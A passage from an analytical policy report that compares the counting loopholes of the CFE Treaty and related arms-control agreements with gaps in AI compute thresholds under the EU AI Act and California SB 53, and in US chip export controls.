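| Given to units in the east | 8,000 | 11,200 | 1,600 |
| Put into storage | 8,400 | 4,700 | 16,400 |
| Used for replacement and repair | None | None | 7,000 |
| Total moved | 16,400 | 15,900 | 25,000 |

American officials told senators in 1990 that the treaty would make the Soviet Union destroy some 100,000 pieces of equipment. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *The CFE Treaty* (1991) put the requirement at about 23,000. That matches the 19,689 cuts required under the Soviet returns plus the 3,738 added by the June settlement, a total of 23,427.

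The committee saw several reasons for the move. Mikhail Gorbachev had already announced unilateral cuts, the Soviet army was leaving Hungary, Czechoslovakia, Poland and Germany under separate agreements, and the Soviet military wanted to avoid having to destroy the weapons. The evidence does not show how much of the movement each reason explains, but the army would have had to relocate its tanks from those four countries even without a treaty.

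The gap was geographic, and the negotiators had chosen the boundary openly. The boundary also made some military sense for a treaty against surprise attack in Europe, because bringing tanks back from Siberia takes time and other governments can see it happening. Reports at the time described many of the weapons as rusting in the open and perhaps two years away from full working order. Western governments still worried about a large stockpile just outside the boundary.

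Moscow therefore promised to destroy or convert at least 6,000 tanks, 1,500 armoured vehicles and 7,000 artillery pieces in the east by 1995. It also said it would not store the transferred weapons in complete sets for military formations, which an army could use to equip new divisions quickly. These promises were political, so the drafters wrote "will" where the binding statement has "shall". Moscow could also scrap older weapons in place of those it had moved, although Soviet representatives assured the Americans that these would not date from the Second World War.

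The promise covered 14,500 items, about a quarter of the equipment moved east. According to the Jamestown Foundation, Russia was still agreeing to honour it in 1996, after the original deadline had passed.

Koulik and Kokoski note that the United States also avoided destroying tanks by sending about 14 percent of those it had in Europe to Egypt and several other countries. The Senate committee expected such transfers to spare the United States from destroying any equipment under the treaty.

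Location also mattered inside the treaty area, because some regions had tighter limits. In November 1995 Russia said it could not meet its limits around St Petersburg and in the northern Caucasus, where it was fighting a war in Chechnya. A new agreement gave it until 31 May 1999 to make much smaller cuts, including 97 of its 1,897 tanks in those regions. The dispute was only about where Russia could keep these tanks, because they already counted in its national total.

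### Named models and dated photographs

Under a definition alone, parties can dispute whether each new vehicle counts. The treaty's Protocol on Existing Types reduced the scope for such disputes by naming the models that counted when the parties signed. It listed 24 types of tank, 49 of armoured personnel carrier, about 100 of artillery and 55 of combat aircraft, among others.

Under the protocol's "type rule", every version of a listed model counts unless the protocol provides otherwise. The entry "M-60", for example, covers all versions of that American tank, so a government could not take an improved M-60 out of the count by renaming it.

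The parties also exchanged technical data and photographs of each type from the side, the front and above. According to State Department notes in the Federation of American Scientists' *Article XXII*, the photographs had to be black and white, measure 13 by 18 centimetres and include a gauge marked in half-metre sections to show the vehicle's size. An inspector could then compare a vehicle with the photographs of its type.

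When a new type or version entered service in the area, its owner had to notify the other parties and supply the same material. They all then had to begin updating the list within 60 days. An update did not count as an amendment to the treaty, so no parliament had to ratify it. This was a practical way to handle new technology, and far quicker than the UN's reviews of the Register.

Accepting the lists did not mean that a government vouched for the technical data another state had supplied. The lists also left out models that only internal security forces held, such as one French armoured vehicle, though its owner still had to report it in the exchange of information.

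For new weapons, the general description in the definition of a tank took precedence over the numerical criteria. If a state built a vehicle that did a tank's job with a gun smaller than 75 mm but more effective, the other parties could argue that it was a tank anyway and propose changing the criteria. The negotiators also agreed in advance that the Centauro, an Italian vehicle then in development, would count as a tank even though it had wheels instead of tracks.

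### Look-alikes

Armies often build ambulances, command posts and tractors on the same hull as a troop carrier. An inspector may be unable to tell them apart from a distance or in a satellite picture. The CFE Treaty defines a look-alike as a vehicle that has the same chassis as a troop carrier and a similar exterior, but has no gun of 20 mm or more and cannot carry an infantry squad. Look-alikes do not count toward the numerical limits, but states must still declare them and open them to inspection. Ambulances are exempt from both requirements because the Geneva Conventions give them a special status.

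A look-alike of an armoured personnel carrier stayed out of the count only if the protocol listed that version. The protocol listed the BTR-40 CP as a look-alike of the Soviet BTR-40, for example, but any other version of the BTR-40 counted, even if it could no longer carry troops. Photographs of look-alikes also had to show the interior and the feature that distinguished them from the carrier.

The hardest case was the MT-LB, a lightly armoured Soviet vehicle that could carry troops or tow a gun. Moscow used most of its MT-LBs to pull anti-tank guns and wanted to keep the vehicle out of the treaty altogether. NATO wanted to count it as a troop carrier. They agreed to treat an MT-LB as a look-alike if its owner removed the left-side seats and welded ammunition racks in their place at six or more points.

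The Soviet Union reported that only 1,300 of its 10,200 MT-LBs lacked the change when the treaty was signed. The other 8,900 therefore did not count toward its limit of 20,000 vehicles in the category. In June 1991 it settled part of the navy dispute the same way, by promising to convert another 753 MT-LBs instead of destroying them.

An army with a workshop could remove a welded rack fairly easily. The State Department nevertheless judged that the change removed the vehicle's capacity to carry troops as effectively as the changes made to many NATO look-alikes did. The exemption also seems less generous because other states learned how many MT-LBs the Soviet Union had and what their interiors looked like, and could check. The UN Register has no similar arrangement for vehicles outside its categories, but a declaration of AI systems could include one for exempt systems.

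A tractor-towed Soviet 100 mm anti-tank gun could also fire indirectly, but the negotiators left it off the artillery list because it was inaccurate in that role.

### Disarming an aircraft on paper and in the workshop

Some combat aircraft had a second cockpit for training pilots. The treaty let each state remove up to 550 of these from the count by reclassifying them as unarmed trainers. Only seven listed models qualified, all from the Warsaw Pact, and the parties could not add to the list.

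An armed aircraft could leave the count only after mechanics took out the weapon mounts, the firing controls, the aiming equipment and any systems for reconnaissance or electronic warfare, and disabled the wiring. At least 42 days before disarming the first aircraft of each model, the owner had to send the other parties a description of the work, with photographs of every part before and after removal. The owner could not refuse to let foreign inspectors examine the finished aircraft.

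The Soviet Union had to give up 1,461 combat aircraft and could meet up to 38 percent of that requirement by reclassifying 550 aircraft. NATO members chose not to use the procedure because their two-seat aircraft were modern fighters that they did not want to disarm.

The Soviet Union could keep 100 attack helicopters of two special versions outside the count if it equipped them for reconnaissance or similar work. NATO had objected that a workshop could quickly turn them back into attack helicopters, but accepted the exemption because the number was small. Some NATO members also wanted to count the Mi-26, a very large transport helicopter. They dropped the idea partly because inspectors would have had to visit many sites with no other equipment subject to limits.

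### Who settles a disagreement?

The treaty created a Joint Consultative Group in which all the parties discussed compliance, updated the lists and resolved doubtful cases. Like the UN's expert groups, it could decide only by consensus, so an accused state could block any finding against it.

The group worked best on technical questions where the parties all wanted an answer. It could not overrule Moscow on the naval units. The United States settled that dispute in direct talks, backed by the threat that nobody would ratify the treaty, and all 22 governments then confirmed the result. The governments could no longer use that threat once the treaty was in force.

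Another early disagreement was over how many places inspectors could visit. The treaty set each state's inspection quota as a percentage of its "objects of verification", mainly military units and storage sites. NATO expected the Soviet Union to declare about 1,600, but it declared 895. At 15 percent, for example, the lower figure would reduce the number of inspections from 240 to 134.

Some of Moscow's explanations were reasonable. It had withdrawn many units from Eastern Europe and merged others. It had also removed all equipment limited by the treaty from its chemical and communications units, and reduced the number of vehicles at some training areas until the areas fell below the threshold for declaration. This was a small, lawful case of a threshold changing behaviour, and it affected the inspections on which the rest of the treaty depended.

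The defences did not prevent every dispute, but the treaty had large effects. In *The CFE Treaty Is Dead*, Simonet (2025) credits it with helping to eliminate more than 72,000 pieces of equipment and with more than 5,500 on-site inspections over 20 years. He worked on the treaty as a French adviser in Vienna and clearly regrets its loss, but few arms registers have achieved results on that scale.

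### Can an army divide an exercise?

The Vienna Document, a separate confidence-building agreement that is politically binding on OSCE members, applies a similar count to soldiers on exercise. Under the 2011 edition, a government must normally give 42 days' notice of an exercise with at least 9,000 troops and must invite observers once the number reaches 13,000. Equipment thresholds also apply, such as 250 tanks for notice and 300 for observers.

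Troops count together only if they take part in the same activity under a single operational command. An army can therefore describe one large exercise as several smaller ones. It would need at least eight separate commands to keep 100,000 soldiers below the observation threshold, and twelve to avoid giving notice as well.

In September 2017 Russia and Belarus held a joint exercise called Zapad, for which they declared about 12,700 troops, 300 short of the number at which the Vienna Document requires states to invite observers. Ursula von der Leyen, then Germany's defence minister, had predicted more than 100,000. Later Western estimates were often lower than hers but still several times the declared figure. Russia denied that the exercise was larger than declared and treated other drills at the time as separate events. Belarus invited some foreign observers, but NATO complained that they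 had less access than the Vienna Document requires.

Western governments' estimates tended to include all forces that seemed to be training for the same war, while the Russian declaration included only the forces Moscow assigned to Zapad. An observer can count tanks on a training ground but will not see the orders that determine whether two exercises share a command. The declared total alone therefore cannot prove that the report was false, but it does show how much a state gains when it can decide what counts as one exercise.

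Belarus first announced about 13,000 troops for Zapad 2025, then said it would cut the exercise roughly in half. It eventually reported about 7,000 troops on its territory, including some 1,000 Russians. Foreign observers, including American officers, attended. On the last day, 16 September, President Vladimir Putin said 100,000 troops were taking part across 41 training grounds. Both figures can be true, since Belarus counted soldiers on its own soil and Putin counted the whole exercise. Observers in Belarus could have seen at most about 7 percent of the force he described.

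### The treaty since 2023

Russia suspended its participation in the CFE Treaty in 2007 and completed its withdrawal on 7 November 2023. The NATO members in the treaty responded by suspending it. Neither side now has to give the other the annual figures or accept the inspections the treaty required.

Russia complained, among other things, that NATO had gained territory on its border where the treaty's limits did not apply. The Baltic states had left the Soviet Union without joining the treaty and later became members of NATO. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American research organisation, records this complaint but rejects another, that NATO's growth could push the alliance over the treaty's limits. Those limits applied to a fixed group of states, which never included the newer members.

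Simonet thinks the treaty's definitions and procedures could still help shape a ceasefire in Ukraine. Negotiators would have to decide again which forces count and where the boundary runs, and many of the drones in that war would need new definitions.

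## What do training-compute thresholds leave out of an AI declaration?

No treaty requires governments to declare their AI models to one another the way the CFE Treaty required them to declare tanks. The nearest equivalent is a handful of laws that require companies to tell the authorities about their largest models. The laws in the European Union, California and New York define size by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Anyone drafting a declaration between states would probably borrow from these laws, much as the drafters of the Arms Trade Treaty borrowed the UN Register's categories along with their gaps.

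### How to count operations

A floating-point operation (FLOP) is one addition or multiplication of numbers in the format that computers use for fractions. Training compute is the total number of these operations used to train a model, while a chip's performance is the number it can do each second. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* (Pistillo et al., 2025) compares training compute to the distance a car has travelled. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which can do 312 trillion operations a second, or 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. About 53,000 of these chips would have to run at full speed for a week to reach 10^25 FLOP, the threshold at which the strictest EU rules begin.

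Developers can estimate the total before they start. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explain how the EU's AI Act applies to such models, give this approximation for large dense language models:

$$C \approx 6 \cdot P \cdot D$$

In the formula *C* ≈ 6*PD*, *C* is the training compute, *P* is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), and *D* is the number of tokens (word fragments) it trains on. The six is the sum of about two operations per parameter to process each token and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. The formula is for dense models, which use every parameter to process every token. Many recent models use only some of their parameters at a time, so the formula overestimates their training compute unless *P* counts only the parameters in use.

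Take an invented model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens:

$$6 \times 10^{11} \times 1.5 \times 10^{13} = 9.0 \times 10^{24}$$

That is 10 percent below the EU threshold. Two trillion more tokens would take it to 1.02 × 10^25, just above.

The other method calculates training compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they run, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve. The invented model would take about six weeks to train on 5,000 Nvidia H100 chips running at half their peak of 989 trillion operations a second.

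The European Commission accepts either method, provided the developer believes the estimate is accurate to within 30 percent. A developer who honestly reports 9.0 × 10^24 may therefore have used as much as 1.17 × 10^25. The *Mogami* cruisers exceeded their declared weight by about the same proportion, though the navy knew the declared figure was false.

### Which models count?

Article 3(63) of the AI Act defines a general-purpose model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The definition contains no number, so the European Commission added a rule of thumb. A model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or make images or video from text. A model that only plays chess, forecasts the weather or transcribes speech falls outside the category even at 10^24 FLOP, just as a supply ship is left out of a count of warships.

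Article 51(2) of the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching that total or of learning that it will, which can be before training starts. The developer must also test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. The count begins with the large pre-training run and continues for the model's whole life, including any training the same developer adds after release.

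California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its training-compute threshold at 10^26 operations. Under section 22757.11 of the state's Business and Professions Code, that total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. The heaviest duties fall only on developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, was amended to follow a similar pattern. Illinois has also passed a law, SB 315.

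| Rule | Threshold | What enters the count | Does revenue matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose model | 10^23 FLOP, plus the ability to generate language, images or video | Operations that directly update the parameters | No |
| EU, systemic risk | 10^25 FLOP | In general, all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities | No |
| EU, model modified by another company | One third of the original model's training compute | The modification | No |
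| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations | The original run and later modifications | Yes, for the heaviest duties |

A revenue test spares small companies, but it would work poorly in a treaty because a government laboratory may have no revenue and could train a very large model without meeting the test.

The EU allows some discretion that an arms register usually lacks. The Commission can designate a model below the 10^25 threshold if it judges the model's capabilities or impact equivalent to those of the most advanced models. A developer above the threshold can argue that its model isn't among the most advanced, but it must supply the evidence and cannot cite its own safety measures. In the UN Register, by contrast, no official can add a 499-ton gunboat that the definition leaves out.

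The United States set the first legal threshold of this type in October 2023, when President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required developers to report on models that took more than 10^26 operations to train. The threshold was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. President Trump revoked the order when he took office in January 2025. At the end of 2024 no known model had crossed 10^26 and about 20 had crossed 10^25, according to Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*.

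The EU's threshold now looks low for a rule about the most advanced models. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably exceed it in the coming months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it, but the Commission had not committed to doing so.

The AI Act's obligations for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2026. The EU's 2026 amendments delayed the rules for high-risk systems but not these obligations, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*. Developers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, so for two years a developer's obligations can depend as much on a model's release date as on its size.

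### What goes into the total?

Two developers can carry out the same number of operations and declare different totals, because each law counts some kinds of work and leaves out others. The EU column below shows how the Commission reads the law in its guidelines, which don't bind the courts.

| Form of compute | EU, 10^25 threshold | California |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counted | Counted |
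| Writing private synthetic training data | Counted, including discarded text | Not mentioned |
| Writing synthetic data that is publicly accessible | Not counted | Not mentioned |
| Training a teacher model for distillation | Not counted | Not mentioned |
| Training a reward model | Not counted | Not mentioned |
| Earlier training of weights that the model reuses | Counted | Counted when the developer modifies an earlier foundation model |
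| Evaluations and failed experiments | Not counted | Not mentioned |
| Computation when people use the model | Not counted | Not counted |

Some of these omissions do little harm. Spending 10^24 FLOP on safety tests does not make a model more capable, and counting the tests would give the developer a reason to run fewer. An omission matters when the uncounted work makes the model more capable.

### Post-training

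In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. In post-training, the developer refines it with selected examples and reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers.

Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training compute. They argued that the known relationships between compute and performance were based on pre-training, and that measuring again after each round of fine-tuning would be a heavy burden on developers. Post-training also used little compute, usually around 1 percent of the pre-training amount and at most about 14 percent in the large models that they knew of. They acknowledged that post-training improvements could be worth as much as a 5-fold to 20-fold increase in training compute, but wanted regulators to account for those improvements by testing the finished model.

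Training compute has become a weaker guide to what a model can do. In 2025, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI training, and writers from Google DeepMind's policy newsletter compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1-high, a model probably built on it with extra training in step-by-step reasoning. Scores rose from 48 to 77 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and from 50 to 95 percent on the hardest problems in a mathematics benchmark. Epoch AI and the newsletter writers estimated that the reasoning training used less than 10 percent as much compute as GPT-4o's pre-training. OpenAI has not confirmed the link between the models or the amount of compute, and some of the gain came from letting o1 work longer on each answer.

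The Chinese model DeepSeek R1-Zero gives cleaner evidence because its scores come from a single training run. Its score on a mathematics competition rose from 10 to 71 percent during reinforcement learning that used about a fifth as much compute as the base model's pre-training.

Epoch AI also reported that compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- to fivefold a year for pre-training. At those rates, reasoning training that starts with a tenth of the compute used for pre-training would catch up within about four to seven months. The supply of chips soon limits growth that fast, but even a short period of it can undermine a definition that counts only pre-training.

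Epoch's researchers concluded that GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released about six months earlier. A list of OpenAI's models ranked by training compute would therefore probably have placed GPT-4.5 above GPT-5, even though GPT-5 was stronger on most tests.

The EU and California both count post-training, but they give its operations the same weight as any others. If the developer of the invented model uses another 10 percent of compute on reasoning training, the total rises from 9.0 to 9.9 × 10^24 operations and stays below the EU threshold. A declaration can therefore include every operation and still barely reflect a large gain in ability, much as a count of fighters is the same with or without tankers.

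### Text that other models write

Developers increasingly train models on synthetic data, meaning text that another model has generated. Generating that text takes computation, and a drafter has to decide whether to count it toward the training compute of the model trained on it.

The European Commission's guidelines count the compute used to generate synthetic training text toward a model's training total, if the text is not publicly accessible. This includes text the developer discards. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the operations used to generate all 100 count.

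Suppose a model with 500 billion parameters writes 1.5 trillion tokens, and the developer of the invented model keeps a third of them. Writing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so the work comes to 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP:

| What the rule counts | Total for the invented model | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|
| No synthetic data | 9.0 × 10^24 | No |
| Only the text kept | 9.5 × 10^24 | No |
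| All the text, as in the EU | 1.05 × 10^25 | Yes |

If the same text were already public, the EU total would return to the figure in the first row. The Commission makes this exception because developers may be unable to tell public synthetic text from everything else on the internet. The exception is sensible, but it means two identical models can have different totals.

Generating synthetic data can take substantial compute. For phi-4, a small model, it took about 25 percent of the pre-training compute budget, according to Epoch AI, which calls this a fairly extreme case. Biden's order did not count such work, and California's law doesn't mention it. Models now also build practice environments, with tasks, tools and scoring rules, and sort and rewrite existing data. Rules written only for data generation may not clearly cover that work.

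### Teachers and reward models

In distillation, a small "student" model is trained to imitate the outputs of a larger "teacher". The student is cheaper to run and keeps much of the teacher's ability. An early example, DistilBERT, retained 97 percent of its teacher's performance with 40 percent fewer parameters and 3 percent of the training compute, according to Epoch AI. Both models were small by today's standards, so those percentages may not hold for a chatbot. But distillation is now common among leading developers. Meta, for instance, distilled the smaller Llama 4 models from a larger one called Behemoth.

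Developing a student model, which is trained on a teacher model's outputs, uses compute in three ways: training the student, training the teacher, and generating the teacher's outputs. The European Commission counts the compute used to train the student but expressly excludes the compute used to train the teacher. The compute used to generate the outputs probably counts when they are private, because the teacher is then generating training data.

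A declaration could reasonably leave out the teacher's own training. One teacher can have many students, and if each student's total included all of the teacher's compute, a tiny model on a phone could count as one of the largest in the world. But leaving out the teacher can make a capable student look small. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that reusing a model in ways like this can cut the compute needed by up to about a factor of ten. At that rate, a student trained with 10^24 FLOP could match a model that took 10^25 to train from scratch.

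New York legislators saw the problem, and the version of the RAISE Act they passed in June 2025 also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the computing cost more than $5 million.

The Commission also leaves out the compute used to train reward models, which score a model's answers during reinforcement learning and so affect what it learns. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's researchers credited reward models and a "universal verifier" for their gold-medal performance at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Like airborne-warning aircraft, reward models make other systems more effective but go uncounted.

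### Who does the extra training?

Developers rarely discard an expensive model. They merge it with others or use its weights, the learned values of its parameters, as the starting point for a new model. The European Commission counts the compute used in the earlier training toward the new model's total. Without that rule, a developer could make a model look small by reporting only the latest stage of its training.

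The compute count becomes less clear when another company modifies the model. The Commission treats that company as the modified model's provider only if it changes the model significantly. As a rough test, the modification must use more than a third of the original training compute. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, it uses a third of the relevant threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 floating-point operations for a model in the systemic-risk class.

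If the developer of the invented model adds 2 × 10^24 FLOP of training, the total becomes 1.1 × 10^25 and the developer must notify the Commission. If another company downloads the model and does the same training, it adds only 22 percent to the original compute. That company would not normally count as the provider, and the original developer did not do the extra training. The two finished models could be identical, yet only the developer's version would clearly have to appear in a declaration.

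The Commission can still deal with such a case, because the one-third test is only indicative and officials can designate a model below the threshold. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications meet the test today and describes the test as mainly forward-looking. It chose a relative test because training a large model on the same amount of new data takes more compute than training a small one, so the same change could meet a fixed threshold in the large model but not in the small one.

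### Computation at the time of use

All the thresholds above measure training compute. After training, a model's operator can let it work on a question for a second or an hour, and recent models often give much better answers with more time. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual compute per answer can make up for about 100 times less training compute. Their figures come from experiments designed for other purposes, and the substitution works only within limits.

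Tools have a similar effect. Giving a model web search and a place to run code lets it do things it can't do alone, as Epoch AI shows with OpenAI's o3, but doesn't change its training compute.

A declaration based on training compute would list a model but not the computers that run it, much as an arms register leaves out ammunition. The omission is harder to avoid for AI, because a developer does not know during training how much computing power each future user will buy. One government might use the model to answer ten questions a day, while another might run a hundred thousand copies of it at once.

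### Which uses does the law exclude?

The omissions described so far all concern model size. Declarations also leave out some models because of who uses them and for what, however much compute went into training them.

**Military use.** Article 2(3) of the AI Act exempts AI systems whose purpose is exclusively military, defence or national security, whoever operates them. A company that sells the same model to the public and to an army must still follow the rules for the public release. The exemption exists because the EU's founding treaties leave national security to member states. California's definition of catastrophic risk also leaves out lawful activity of the federal government.

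Unlike the AI Act, the UN Register covers military equipment. If diplomats copied the AI Act's scope into an arms control agreement, its declarations would cover civilian models and omit military ones.

The EU AI Act exempts models that developers build and use solely for scientific research (Article 2(6)), and research, testing and development before a model goes on the market (Article 2(8)). The definition of a general-purpose model in Article 3(63) contains a similar exemption. The European Commission expects early notice of a large training run only from developers who intend to put the model on the market, so a developer with no such plan doesn't have to announce a run, however large it is.

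The CFE Treaty had a similar exclusion for research and testing, but other governments could challenge an implausible claim. The AI Act has no equivalent procedure between states.

Universities train models to study them, and lawmakers created the research exemption to spare that work excessive paperwork. The Commission also raised its lower threshold to 10^23 after a public consultation, because the smaller models among its examples came from academic groups and non-profit researchers.

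A company can use a model internally for months before it sells access, or never sell access. The European Commission treats an internal model as being on the market if the company needs it to provide a product or service to others, or if it affects people's rights in the EU. A model that helps engineers write the company's software could qualify. A company could argue either way about a model that only helps researchers design the next one.

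California goes further by requiring large developers to assess catastrophic risks from the internal use of their frontier models and send a summary to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. The law is meant to catch dangers that can arise before release, some of which a test based on sales would have missed.

The EU AI Act does not cover a model that stays entirely outside the EU market, much as the limits in the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe did not cover Soviet tanks east of the Urals. If a developer clearly rules out distribution and use in the Union, but a customer builds the model into a product there anyway, the Commission treats the customer as the model's provider.

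These exclusions can combine with the omissions in the compute count. The table below covers a hypothetical state that declares all the models on its territory under definitions like the EU's and reads the research exemption broadly.

| Invented model | Training compute (10^24 FLOP) | In the declaration? |
|---|---|---|
| Public chatbot | 50 | Yes |
| Another company's public chatbot | 12 | Yes |
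| Research model that its developer never releases | 200 | No, research |
| Phone assistant distilled from that research model | 8 | No, below the threshold |
| Defence ministry's model | 100 | No, military use |
| Weather model | 2 | No, not general-purpose |

The state has used 3.72 × 10^26 FLOP and declares 6.2 × 10^25, so its declaration covers 17 percent of its compute and 33 percent of its models. If the declaration also included research and military models, it would cover 97 percent of the compute. In this example, excluding those uses leaves out far more compute than the threshold does.

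The phone assistant accounts for only 2 percent of the compute, but that figure probably understates what went into it, because it was distilled from the largest model in the table. The declaration omits the larger model because nobody released it. It also omits the phone assistant, because the larger model's training compute doesn't count toward the assistant's total.

### Does a smaller total mean a weaker model?

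Heim and Koessler argued that developers would find a compute threshold hard to evade. With a given architecture and training algorithm, less compute produces a less capable model, so a developer who stays under the limit gets a less dangerous one. They thought a benchmark score would be easier to manipulate, because a developer could change the score without making the model much less capable. Cloud companies can also check how much compute a customer uses without seeing the model, which makes a false report riskier.

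In 1930, a ship's weight was a similar guide to its guns, but only for a given design. Japan's designers fitted most of a destroyer's weapons on a torpedo boat, which made it less stable. AI developers can also change the design, and many of the changes described above have no such drawback. Heim and Koessler's argument therefore depends heavily on its condition that the architecture and algorithm are *given*.

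They knew that algorithms improve, but regarded this as ordinary progress rather than evasion. They also expected that if compute stopped tracking risk, it would do so gradually. OpenAI released its first o1 model in September 2024, a month after the latest revision of their paper, and reasoning training spread through the industry within a year.

For a regulator, it may not matter much whether a model falls below the threshold because of progress or evasion. Research that Pistillo and colleagues cite suggests that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling training compute about every nine months. If that rate held for three years, a developer could match the performance of a 10^25 FLOP model with about 6 × 10^23 FLOP. Many models would then have the abilities that lawmakers had in mind when they chose the threshold but still fall below it, even though nobody had set out to avoid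 it.

Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, a 2024 newsletter article, criticised fixed thresholds because they cover more small companies as compute gets cheaper. If lawmakers raise the threshold to spare those companies, they miss efficient models that match the previous year's largest models. Eighteen months after GPT-4 appeared, models with 8 billion parameters matched it on important benchmarks. The article also warned that a developer might divide training among several sites so that its full size is not visible at any single data centre. This would hide operations that the law still counts, so it is closer to a false report than a lawful omission.

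Pistillo and Villalobos quote the legal scholar Sandra Wachter, who argues that the threshold gives developers an incentive to get under it without necessarily making their models safer. There is little evidence for this. The obvious test is to look for models clustered just below 10^25 FLOP, but developers rarely publish their training compute, and outside estimates are too rough to distinguish a model at 9 × 10^24 from one at 1.1 × 10^25.

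The incentive to stay below the threshold also differs between developers. A company competing for first place trains far above 10^25 FLOP and would lose its business if it stayed below. The incentive is stronger for a smaller company whose model would land near the threshold anyway, and Bertuzzi's report suggests that there are now many such companies.

Defenders of thresholds mostly accept that compute is a crude measure. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written soon after California's governor vetoed an earlier bill in 2024, described the threshold as a first filter that regulators use to choose which models to test, with any restrictions based on the test results. Without a filter, every start-up would have to pay for expensive evaluations of models that almost certainly pose no serious danger. Heim and Koessler wanted the same two-stage system, and Epoch AI agrees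 that the most advanced abilities will probably keep appearing where developers use the most compute.

This defence is convincing if the aim is to find the first model that can help an amateur build a biological weapon, because the largest training runs are a sensible place to look. It is less convincing for a declaration between states, whose readers want to know how much capability another country has. A filter for dangerous models may miss the tenth-best model without much harm, but a declaration that omits that model, with thousands of copies of it in use, understates the country's capability.

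Given Heim and Koessler's argument, some of these omissions matter more than others. Simply training a smaller model reduces its capability, so a drafter need not worry much about that case. Leaving out post-training would now be a serious mistake, but the EU and California both include it, though how much weight it deserves is still an open question. Leaving out the teacher's training remains a real gap, because a student can keep much of the teacher's ability without the teacher's compute counting toward its total. The gap is smaller if the declaration also covers the teacher, since a student usually doesn't go far beyond what its teacher can do.

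Training-compute thresholds also leave out the compute used when a model is run. This gap favours rich users, because a government can pay for a thousand times the usual compute on each question and an amateur may not be able to.

The argument that developers must accept a weaker model to keep it out of the count doesn't apply to military and unreleased models. A defence ministry could train a system with 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the EU threshold, and Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act would still exempt it.

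## What happened when AI chips were defined by performance limits?

A declaration could count chips instead of models. A few factories make nearly all advanced chips, and chips are physical objects that inspectors can find. But the drafters would still have to decide which chips count. Since October 2022, the United States has required licences to export advanced AI chips to China, and it has used numerical limits to define which chips the rule covers. These limits restrict sales and don't create a register, but they are the closest AI parallel to the naval treaties because a company with a large market at stake could see the exact limit and design a chip to fit under it.

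### The 2022 test

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security set the first limits in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). The rule covered a chip only if it had both a processing performance of at least 4,800 and the ability to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second (GB/s) or more.

The bureau later named the first figure total processing performance (TPP):

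$$\text{TPP} = \text{operations per second, in trillions} \times \text{bit length of the operation}$$

The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip handles. Many chips can do twice as many 8-bit operations as 16-bit ones in the same time, so multiplying by the bit length gives the same score at either length. In the bureau's example, 600 trillion operations at 8 bits and 300 trillion at 16 bits both score 4,800.

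Nvidia's A100 does 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second:

$$312 \times 16 = 4{,}992$$

The A100's total processing performance (TPP) is 4 percent above the limit, and its links to other chips run at 600 GB/s, exactly the minimum. These figures are so close to the thresholds that the drafters probably had this chip in mind. Nvidia responded with the A800, which has the same TPP but links of only 400 GB/s, so it needed no licence. It also sold the H800, a version of its newer H100 with slower links. The H100's TPP is more than three times the limit, but a chip needed a licence only if it met both conditions.

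Slower links do slow the training of large models, because developers train them on thousands of chips that exchange results after every step. Suppose a step takes 80 milliseconds of calculation and 20 milliseconds of exchange at 600 GB/s. At 400 GB/s the exchange takes 30 milliseconds, so the whole step takes 110 milliseconds instead of 100. In this invented case the buyer loses a third of the bandwidth but only 9 percent of the training speed.

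The drafters had guarded against simpler tricks. The rule covered chips that "have or are programmable to have" fast links, so Nvidia could not sell an A100 with its links slowed by a software setting that the buyer could undo. The naval treaties had no such clause, as the *Mogami* class showed. The rule also judged a chip by the highest performance its maker claimed in a manual or brochure. Makers have a reason not to understate that figure, because a chip advertised as slow will sell less, and customers can measure the speed themselves.

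Nvidia's choice to slow the links on an existing chip follows the same logic as a navy's. China had provided at least a fifth of the company's data-centre revenue, according to RTTNews' *Nvidia Resumes H200 Chip Production For China After Receiving Purchase Orders* (2026), so accepting the licence requirement would have been expensive. A false specification would soon have been discovered. Slowing the links cost little by comparison.

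### Density takes the place of bandwidth

The A800 stayed outside the limits for about a year. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), officials wrote that chips below the first limits could offer "nearly comparable AI model training capability". They dropped the condition on links, which brought in the A800 and H800, and added a new measure:

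$$\text{Performance density} = \frac{\text{TPP}}{\text{chip area in mm}^2}$$

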